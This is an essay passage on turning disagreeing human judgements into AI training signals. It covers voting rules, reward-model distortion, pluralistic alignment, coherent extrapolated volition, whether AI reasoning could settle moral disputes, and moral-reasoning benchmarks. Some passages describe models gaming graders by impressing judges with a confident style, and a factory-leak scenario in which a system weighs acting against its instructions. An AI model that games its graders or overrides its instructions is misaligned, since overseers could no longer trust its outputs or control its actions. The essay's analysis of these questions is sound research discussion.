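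Suppose three raters rank a chatbot's answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to both B and C.

A reward model is trained on single comparisons, not on these rankings, but it reaches the same order. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent of those with C, an average of 60. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70. C averages 20. The standard formula for reward models, fitted to these figures, predicts that only 42 per cent of raters will prefer A to B, although 60 per cent do.

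If the developers remove C, A beats B by three to two. C had no chance of winning, but including it changed the winner. Every rater places C directly below B, so C could be a clumsy rewording of B. Someone who wanted B to win could add it deliberately. Conitzer's group warns that near-copies are common among chatbot answers and that the Borda count handles them badly.

B may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while two raters rank A last, perhaps because they find it offensive. But they may equally think A is only slightly worse than the others. Rankings don't show how strongly raters feel, so the Borda count uses the number of options between A and B as a rough substitute.

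Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which strength of feeling matters. A company trains a chatbot to advise school pupils on applying to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. If 80 pupils each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant and 20 each gain 50, the information loses a vote by 80 to 20, even though it does 1,000 units of good and 80 of harm.

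Training on comparisons ranks answers by their average benefit if people's differences from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Otherwise it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

A similar problem arises when developers mix standards. In one dataset, raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half rated the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one trained on both halves. The researchers then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The better version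 rated the harmful answer higher only 13 per cent of the time and was nearly as accurate about helpfulness. This method treats disagreement as a reason for caution. That suits dangerous requests, but on a political question it could lead a chatbot to avoid any answer that a minority strongly disliked.

People can also manipulate a vote once they know the rule. If two of A's three supporters pretend to like B least, the scores become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and A wins. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, so the average is 5. The first rater can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median prevents this, because it stays at 6. But under every reasonable voting rule, voters can gain from dishonesty in some situations.

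The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast range of answers and changes as it learns. But it also argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it.

### How much benefit a bad rule can lose

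Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average benefit such training could lose. In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. When users compare two answers, a version of the reward-model formula gives the probability that they choose x over y:

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))),

where u is the user's benefit and β measures how reliably choices follow benefits. Distortion is the highest average benefit that any system could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the trained system provides, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had.

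Suppose people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time, which makes β about 4.6. Suppose also that 19 per cent of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from the others, while the rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority chooses A 99 per cent of the time, and the majority chooses against it only 61 per cent of the time, so every pair of answers splits the raters almost evenly. A provides an average benefit of 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for each other answer, but the data would look the same if the minority benefited from B instead of A.

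Gölz and colleagues proved that, if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For a β of 4.6, the limit is about 2.34. It rises as people choose more reliably, because someone with a slight preference then chooses almost as consistently as someone with a strong one. If each user makes several comparisons, a clever method might use the patterns in their choices to identify the minority's favourite.

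One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that raters would, on average, prefer to any other mixture at least half the time. For Kate, Leo and Mina, it would pick each plan with probability one third.

Ordinary training on a reward model does worse. With a β of 4.6, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only that its distortion is at most about 5.5, even if the system is free to give any answer. Developers usually require the system to stay close to its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a popular answer C, and rarely compare A with B. B can do slightly better than A against C because a tiny minority loves B, although A is more useful on average. If the original system almost never produces C, training cannot make C common, so the system learns to give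 B.

These are worst-case results, and they don't show that today's chatbots lose this much. The exponential loss arises when the answers that raters compare differ greatly from those the system normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when raters compare answers like the system's normal ones. They also model one question at a time, which leaves out what a system learns from similar questions.

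The limit still matters for disputes about values because it remains even when raters are perfectly honest and data is unlimited. But it matters only to someone who thinks that the average is the right target and that one person's 0.1 can be compared with another's. Gölz and colleagues themselves call a high average necessary but not sufficient when people differ.

### When no answer is acceptable to everyone

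In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard than a high average, asking whether one AI system could act in ways that every cultural group finds morally acceptable. In their model, each group judges every action in every situation as either acceptable or not. A system is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept.

They assume that each group judges by a consistent standard, that in at least one situation one group accepts an action that another rejects, and that every action the system might take is acceptable to at least one group. They intend the third assumption to stop the system from refusing to act. They conclude that no single system can satisfy every group.

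The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions as written. Suppose a canteen can serve only one dish, and one group accepts pork while another rejects it. If both groups accept lentils, the canteen can serve lentils. The conclusion requires that no available action be acceptable to all the groups. Habib and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement elsewhere in the paper, but with that assumption, the impossibility follows directly from the definition of universal alignment.

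If five groups each accept only their own preferred action, and the system picks each action a fifth of the time, every group finds the system's behaviour unacceptable four times out of five. Habib and colleagues say that maximising overall welfare requires this equal mixture. But if the groups count equally, always choosing one group's action satisfies just as many groups on average, and satisfies that group every time. The equal mixture follows only from a further principle of fairness, such as making the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

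They also allow for degrees of acceptance. Suppose each group gives its own favourite action a score of 1 and every other action 0.1, and will tolerate a system whose average score is at least 0.4. With three groups, an equal mixture of their favourites averages 0.4 for each group. With four, it averages 0.325, and every group rejects it. The calculation is correct but leaves out compromises. An action that every group scored at 0.5 would satisfy them all, however many groups there were.

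*Mission Impossible* therefore shows that more data cannot produce a universally acceptable action where none exists. It can't show how often no such action exists, because that depends on which actions are available and what people will tolerate. It recommends letting raters approve several options or veto one, instead of always choosing between two, which would help researchers find out.

### Who chooses the rule

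Social choice theory is the study of how to turn individual judgements into collective decisions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it, because developers already combine people's judgements, mostly without examining the rule they use to do so. They expect deliberately chosen methods to be fairer, to miss fewer important facts and to win wider support.

In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to each question, and an openly stated voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. The system uses these predictions to simulate a vote among a representative sample of people, even on questions whose answers nobody has rated. This would be quick, but a resident could reasonably object that the system had predicted her vote instead of asking for it.

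Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that combining people's views cannot replace moral reasoning. Designers must still make moral choices about who takes part, how to measure their views and which rule to use. In the town, somebody has to decide whether hauliers from elsewhere get a vote, whether a majority may vote on demolishing other people's homes at all, and whether a household that would lose its home counts for more than one that would save two minutes a day. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of crime-prediction software, which the communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct.

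Baum and Slavkovik also show that the same choices arise when a system combines values instead of votes. In their example, a social media company must decide whether to remove the photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The child's dignity counts against keeping it, while public access and historical memory count in favour. The company may keep the photograph if an option needs two considerations in its favour, but it may neither keep nor remove it if a single consideration against an option rules that option out.

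Conitzer and colleagues raise most of these questions themselves, and they don't assume that everyone's vote must count equally in AI development. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much a vote achieves than about what designers must decide. The best defence of voting is that people who disagree about the road may still agree on a fair way to decide. They can agree more easily before anyone can predict who will win under each rule.

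### Systems that give more than one answer

A chatbot often doesn't need a collective answer, because it can give two people different replies to the same moral question without either reply affecting the other person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a system to reflect disagreement instead of settling it.

An Overton pluralistic system, named after the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable (the Overton window), gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Asked about the town's road, it would set out the case for each plan. A steerable system answers from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a Buddhist or libertarian one. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 per cent of residents favour the longer road, it recommends that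 road 60 per cent of the time. Researchers can use such a system to test survey questions before putting them to people.

Each of these requires moral choices. For the Overton form, somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a generous standard can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Steerable systems need limits on which perspectives they will adopt, and they can reduce a culture to a stereotype. Designers of a system that copies a population's views must decide which population to copy, and the system will repeat that population's harmful opinions. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard training makes models less representative of the range of people's views.

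These methods work best when people who disagree can each have their own answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for the evening. Communities could similarly use separate AI systems, but a government may need one system whose decisions affect all its citizens.

The town can't split up in this way, because it can build only one road. An Overton pluralistic system could help residents understand each other's reasons before they decide, and a steerable one could help each side make its case, but neither would choose the route. A distributional system could choose by a weighted lottery, but the residents would then have to accept letting a lottery decide whether 60 families lose their homes. In a hospital, a system that copied a 70–30 split in public opinion would treat two patients in identical circumstances differently.

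*LIVS* (2025) describes the same problem in planning public spaces. The project used residents' judgements to train a system to produce images of these spaces. About half of the comparisons remained neutral, and the researchers concluded that no single fixed system could resolve all the local conflicts. The city can build only one design on each site, even if the software can generate a different one for every resident.

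An AI system that acts on someone's behalf may also be unable to present both sides. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine leading models on decisions of this kind. In one scenario, a system monitoring a factory detects a growing chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spread. The system can intervene or leave the matter to a person, and both choices have consequences. Across the study's three scenarios, rewording the situation without changing any morally relevant detail changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Developers who had agreed on a fair voting rule would still have to check that the system's decisions followed the vote and not the wording of the case.

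## Whether better reasoning by AI would end moral disagreement

A town needs a voting rule only if its people still disagree when they have finished arguing. Some optimists expect AI to improve the arguing so much that there would be little left to vote on. Their case has four premises:

1. Most moral disagreement rests on mistakes about facts or logic.
2. AI will correct those mistakes.
3. People who reason without such mistakes will come to hold the same moral view.
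4. That view will be correct, or as good as correct.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance that all four are true at only 41 per cent.

### Disagreements that facts could settle

Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, expects that people could eventually end almost all moral disagreement just by discovering facts. In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), he accepts Hume's point that facts alone can't fully determine what we ought to do. But he thinks most disagreements that seem to be about ultimate values are actually about something else.

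One of Dickens's examples concerns personal identity. Some people believe that an outcome can be better only if it is better for a particular person, so they see creating a new happy person as very different from making an existing person happier. Dickens replies that there may be no deep fact that makes someone the same person from one year to the next. In that case, changing the course of a life also creates someone new, and the distinction disappears. He also thinks there are facts about whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one, and about how one person's experiences compare with another's. The latter would supply the comparison that Harsanyi's weighted sum needs and that Robbins thought no observation could provide.

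Other disagreements might end once people noticed conflicts among their own views. Suppose Alice would rather give money to one named child than to a larger group of strangers. Dickens asks her to imagine that the same money could help that child and several others, but she would never learn who the child was. He argues that she would surely prefer this, so the name can't matter as much as she thought.

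However, consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. Many people care about animal welfare and also eat meat from factory farms. They could become consistent by changing their diet or by caring less about animals. Dickens finds it conceivable but unlikely that they would come to care less.

He may also be too quick to assume that people who disagree are making a mistake. Many people deny that a vast population with barely worthwhile lives could be better than a small, very happy one, and he thinks this is because they can't grasp large numbers. But Hájek and Rabinowicz avoid the conclusion that the vast population is better by arguing that some populations are incommensurable, which doesn't depend on misunderstanding large numbers. The argument about identity has a similar gap. Someone could accept that there is no deep fact about identity and still give priority to people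 who already exist, because they have plans that a bad policy would ruin.

Dickens himself lists four moral beliefs that he can't imagine any investigation supporting or refuting:

- Pleasure is good and suffering is bad.
- Nothing matters except good and bad experiences.
- Other people's experiences matter, as well as one's own.
- Everyone's experiences matter equally, whatever their species.

He says nearly everyone accepts the first and third but many reject the other two, and he sees no way to settle those disputes. The disputes have wide effects. For example, residents who agreed on exactly how much distress the town's new road would cause could still disagree about whether evicting 60 households is wrong for some further reason, such as a right to stay in one's home.

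### Facts that people dispute because of their values

Public arguments are often about facts. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, cultural conflict influences policy mainly by making people disagree about consequences, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, rather than about the law's aims. If so, a machine that could reliably measure deterrence might end much of the argument over the death penalty.

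Better reasoning by AI might not end moral disagreement if people's values shape what they believe about the facts. Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) tested this in *Motivated Political Reasoning*, a preregistered online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people. It covered migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. The researchers found that moral values influenced factual beliefs, that the effect depended on people's existing political leanings, and that it made factual beliefs more polarised.

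People who hold a factual belief because of their moral views may keep those views after the belief is corrected, and find another fact to dispute. But values can influence beliefs without determining them, so corrections may still change some minds. To find out how many, researchers could ask supporters and opponents of the death penalty whether they would support it if it deterred nobody, and whether they would support it if it prevented many murders. People who gave the same answer to both questions would be those whose position didn't depend on deterrence.

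Some moral disputes would probably persist however well AI reasoned. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, list seven features that distinguish radical moral disagreements from ordinary ones. These include a conflict between incompatible values on a matter that needs a decision, and a refusal to change position even under ideal conditions. The list helps to identify radical disagreements, but it doesn't show what share of moral disagreement they make up.

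### Whether people would accept the corrections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it. He compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, we have reason to expect a great deal from better reasoners, and 2,000 years of disagreement between philosophers is weak evidence of what they would conclude.

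Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill quote this passage in their essay for Forethought and agree that AI will very probably come to reason about ethics better than any human. They also expect it to remove many factual mistakes and errors of logic that people recognise as soon as someone points them out. They are less sure that people will want the results. They observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to achieve its aims, not whether the aims are wrong. People could choose AI advisers in the same way.

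Even someone who trusted the adviser might decline the advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person buying a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. What someone would believe after a million years of thought may also be too far from their current beliefs to explain to them, just as no one could convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

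### Coherent extrapolated volition

A machine could avoid having to persuade anyone by working out what people would want after reflection and acting on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a system that would do this for all of humanity. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

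Yudkowsky extended this from facts to character. He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says it is to protect others, and Fred also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. An AI using this definition would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the killing, so it would not count the killing as something Fred wants.

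The system would have to measure three kinds of difficulty, which Yudkowsky called "spread", "muddle" and "distance". Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might develop in several directions. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are today.

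For Yudkowsky, people's wishes cohere when many of them strongly want the same thing, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly object. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He also wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

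In the town, the system might predict that every resident would, on reflection, oppose evicting people without compensation, and it could then rule that out. But if half the residents still favoured the road through the neighbourhood after reflection and half opposed it, the system would have no coherent wish to carry out.

Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory to be found, and he didn't assume that reflection would lead everyone to one. He also accepted that different ways of setting up the system might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and said this would be fine as long as the result was a nice place to live. He meant the system only as a starting point, which could be replaced if people were predicted to want something else.

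Yudkowsky offered the predicted result as the right answer only in the sense that he would give it himself if he knew more and had grown up further with everyone else. A moral realist can object that well-informed people who agreed with each other might still be wrong. The prediction would also be hard to check. Yudkowsky pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral improvements, so disgust among people today is poor evidence that a prediction has failed. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But the judge might stop a real improvement because of today's values, or approve a disaster after learning to distrust them.

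### Why reflection might drive people apart

People with very different moral views nearly all value health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence of convergence, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well will want to cure malaria, and so will someone who thinks what counts is getting what one wants.

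The agreement may end when technology can do more than cure diseases. Here are four ways to improve a life, each with invented scores for how much pleasure the life contains and how fully it satisfies the person's preferences.

| Life | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life today | 10 | 10 |
| The same life without disease | 30 | 30 |
| Constant bliss with almost no remaining wishes | 1,000 | 5 |
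| Every ambition fulfilled, through long effort | 40 | 1,000 |

If only the first two lives are possible, people who hold either view would choose the second. If all four are possible, one side would choose constant bliss, and the other, which values satisfied preferences, would choose fulfilled ambition. Each side would think the other's choice wastes nearly everything that could have been achieved, and those who value satisfied preferences would think constant bliss worse than ordinary life today. More powerful optimisation leads the two sides to favour different options even though their views have not changed.

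Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so the present closeness of their moral views doesn't show where those views are heading.

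The comparison with walkers works only if nothing draws them together. A proof brings mathematicians who started with different guesses into agreement. An optimist who believes that moral arguments have the same effect will expect more reflection to bring people closer. The comparison therefore shows that people who agree now could disagree later, but not how likely that is.

Past moral progress may not be evidence that better reasoning would end moral disagreement. Most societies have abolished slavery, and in recent centuries many have come to support democracy and equal rights for women. But Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations for this trend, such as the success of industrial economies with liberal values, or pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They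 also point out that people tend to approve of a trend that produced their own values. And the groups that benefited from past reforms could usually protest, unlike chickens in factory farms or artificial minds designed never to complain.

### What realism and anti-realism imply

If moral realism is true, there are correct answers for careful reasoners to find, so they are more likely to converge on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the difficulty would then be motivation, because the correct view would probably seem strange, even alien, to most people. Some philosophers believe that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. On that view, people might avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices, just as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think people can make a moral judgement without being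 motivated to act on it, in which case everyone might agree that they ought to give and still not do so.

A realist may doubt that the truth would be so alien. Many realists think we learn about morality partly through our intuitions about particular cases. If those intuitions are good evidence, the correct view should fit a fair number of them.

If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, but people have less reason to converge on the same moral views. On the simplest version of this position, an outcome is better from a person's point of view if that person prefers it. People already prefer different things, so they can't converge if everyone keeps their present preferences. On a more refined version, what matters is what each person would prefer after ideal reflection. But people must then decide what counts as ideal, including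 how much weight to give to intuitions about cases and to simple principles, and which arguments should persuade them. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways should all make the same choices.

Even people who share a moral theory can disagree about many questions. Two people may both become utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, but disagree about which experiences are the happiest. This would become a practical question if a machine could produce kinds of experience nobody has had. Dickens might reply that a science of consciousness could answer it. Such a science might measure how intense an experience is, but people could still disagree about whether calm contentment is better than excitement.

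Moorhouse and MacAskill need very precise convergence because they think only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one possible. Most disputes can be resolved with much less. Suppose the town's residents start out valuing the loss of a home, beyond its market price, at anything from £100,000 to £1 million. The two road plans are equally good at £300,000, so the residents disagree about which to build. If reflection narrows the range to £400,000 to £700,000, they still disagree about the value of a home, but they all want the road to go around the neighbourhood. If it narrows the range to £250,000 to £350,000, they still disagree about the road, even though their values are much closer, and they might look for a compromise.

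### Training towards answers that nobody can check

Even if there are correct moral answers, developers would need a way to train a machine to find them. Nothing like a proof checker exists for deciding whether the town may evict 60 households, so the training reward has to come from a person's judgement of the answer or from a model that imitates such judgements.

Suppose a philosopher grades thousands of answers and developers train a model to get high grades. The model will get better at whatever raises its grades, which may be sound argument but may also be a confident style or agreement with the philosopher's own school. The philosopher could grade a polished wrong answer above a clumsy correct one, and would have no answer key to reveal the error.

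In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally impossible to verify but is still fairly optimistic. The blogger thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to work out the correct answers to major moral questions is possible at all. This is a personal estimate with no calculation or timeframe given. The blogger is more confident that AIs would at least get closer to the right answers than humans do.

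The main argument is that people already know many things they can't verify. We know that stars still exist after they move beyond the edge of the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false traces of a longer past. Evolution made our ancestors intelligent for reasons unrelated to philosophy, and philosophical ability came as a side effect. Developers could aim at that ability directly. Philosophy also needs few experiments, so an AI could work on it quickly.

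A sceptic can accept the examples about stars and time without accepting that anyone has similar knowledge of disputed moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophers have learned some less obvious things, such as that the best outcome isn't always the one with the highest average happiness. But they reached that conclusion largely by consulting intuitions most of them share. When intuitions conflict, using this method requires first deciding whose to trust.

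The post also raises the possibility that intelligence would only make an AI's beliefs more consistent. If its starting points were wrong, its beliefs would be consistent but wrong.

### A ladder of AI judges

One proposal in the post relies on people's ability to, often, recognise better work than they can produce. Many philosophers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work was excellent, though they couldn't have written his books. Under the proposal, human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to produce an AI somewhat better at philosophy than its graders. That AI would grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders would assess skill and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

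Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar appeal to the same asymmetry in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a survey of moral tests for language models. They say that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and that developers can use good checkers to train better models. Checking is clearly easier for a sudoku or a mathematical proof, where the checker can apply fixed rules. It is less clear that a judge of moral arguments can distinguish one that is better than his own from one that merely impresses him.

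Small failures could build up over generations of AI models. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of rewarding better reasoning in the next, and a 5 per cent chance of rewarding a talent for impressing judges. If one failure spoils every later generation, the chance of ten generations without a failure is about 60 per cent. Human philosophers could test later models on old problems, but they would find it harder to judge the arguments they most wanted help with.

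Bentham's Bulldog admits two other weaknesses. The ability to recognise better philosophy might fail beyond some level. Philosophical skill might also not favour any one conclusion, in which case separate processes of improvement could produce an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian who reason equally well. The blogger still expects that enough skill would reveal some moral truths, much as enough knowledge of biology reveals the truth of evolution. But biologists had evidence from fossils and breeding experiments that didn't depend on their existing skill.

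### Selecting methods on questions with known answers

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to use checkable evidence to help answer moral questions, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, another might favour simple theories, and a third might give more weight to judgements about particular cases than to general principles. The developers would test them on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. They would then put moral questions to the AIs whose methods had done best, and perhaps combine their answers.

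The plan would probably remove some errors. An AI that ignored the size of a problem would make bad forecasts of how many people a flood would displace, and would also undervalue help for large numbers of victims. Testing its flood forecasts could rule out that AI before anyone asked it about ethics.

But the test can't distinguish between methods that differ only on moral questions. Suppose two AIs predict traffic and building costs equally well, but one starts from the intuition that evicting people is seriously wrong in itself and the other from the intuition that only happiness matters. Both would pass the test, and they would disagree about the road. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reaching moral truth may require the right starting intuitions, and that good reasoning about checkable questions may consist largely of finding simple theories that fit the data. A preference for simple theories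 works well in physics, but a pluralist about values would object to assuming that it works in ethics.

### When agreement between models is evidence

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AIs where different models or methods give similar answers, because models that were all finding the truth should converge on it. How strongly their agreement supports an answer depends on how likely they were to agree even if they were wrong.

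Suppose someone thinks a moral claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and two models would both endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. When both endorse it, its probability rises to 90 per cent. But if the models learned from much the same text, and would both endorse the claim 80 per cent of the time even if it were false, their agreement raises the probability only to about 53 per cent.

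Tests on questions with known answers suggest that AI models often make the same mistakes. If 15 models each got 80 per cent of questions right and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 real models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

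*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Among 349 models, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory comparison of four models from two companies, in which all four failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The models made some of their shared mistakes with high confidence, but the sample was too small to show reliably that the mistakes matched more often than chance would predict.

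The same problem affects a ladder of AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes how shared errors made consensus among AI judges look more reliable than it was, across many combinations of models and prompts. The researchers propose giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. To measure that correlation, they need to know which judgements were errors, and nobody can know that about a moral question without first answering the question.

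Shulman's plan would vary how the AIs reason, but they might still all learn from the same modern texts. Agreement would mean more if models trained on writing from very different periods and traditions also reached the same moral conclusion after reflection. Even then, humans would have written all the texts, so the agreement might reflect something common to human psychology. An anti-realist could be satisfied with that, but a realist would want a reason to think that human psychology tracks the truth.

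### Tests of moral reasoning

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 that tried to measure how well AI models reason about ethics. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, usually from members of the public or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. The reviewers object that reasonable people can disagree about many of these cases, so no single answer deserves to be the standard. They also found only one study in which the models had to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information. In nearly all the others, the researchers had already highlighted those details.

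Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues tried to assess moral reasoning without needing a correct verdict. In *MoReBench* (2025), they had moral philosophers write separate criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected. An AI judge decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. It showed that models favour particular moral frameworks, and that the usual relationship between a model's size and its performance doesn't predict how well it reasons about morality.

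The best models did worse on the benchmark than one might expect. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this was partly due to the test itself. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had written ordinary answers, which seldom mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too. For 100 dilemmas, the benchmark's AI judge checked how many of the philosophers' points each list contained, giving more weight to the important ones.

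| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were stricter than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Some combined two requirements, or required an answer to make its point in a particular way. Zhu and Lazar used one AI model to rewrite criteria and another to review the changes, altering 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

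This is good evidence that the original scores understated how many relevant considerations the models can identify, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Rewriting criteria to be more general usually makes them easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the models' reasoning was poor. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, did nearly as well as the largest ones at writing lists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models have a lot of moral knowledge, but a long list of standard considerations might match many criteria by luck. Researchers could check this by giving the judge lists that models had written for a different dilemma and counting the matches.

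The models' lists also included points that the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas, two methods of comparison both found 5,748 points only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. At least 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting practical steps. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may not count as moral considerations.

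A resident who wanted advice about the road would learn from such a list what to consider. She would still have to weigh the points against each other, and the benchmark shows less about that. Zhu and Lazar say their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. They also did not have human philosophers write ordinary answers, so nobody knows whether a person would score above or below 70.

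Results from the other studies they review are mixed. One found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Another found that cognitive biases were stronger in models' moral decisions than in people's. These results are consistent with Libert and colleagues' finding that rewording a case could almost completely reverse what a model did, and with results from the Moral Dilemma Dataset, where models often gave one-sided verdicts on questions that divided people. An adviser with these weaknesses could introduce errors as well as correct them.

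### Persuading people and being right

People may follow the advice anyway. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The study measured readers' impressions of the advice. Those impressions would be useful evidence of its quality if readers could reliably recognise good moral advice, but people who disagree about ethics also disagree about which advice is good.

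If AI advisers persuaded everyone in the town to build the same road, they would end the disagreement without showing that the road was the right one. We know something about which arguments convince people, but much less about whether people are right to be convinced. The philosopher Peter Singer persuaded Dickens that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, but Dickens says we have no theory of what makes an argument for a moral position good.

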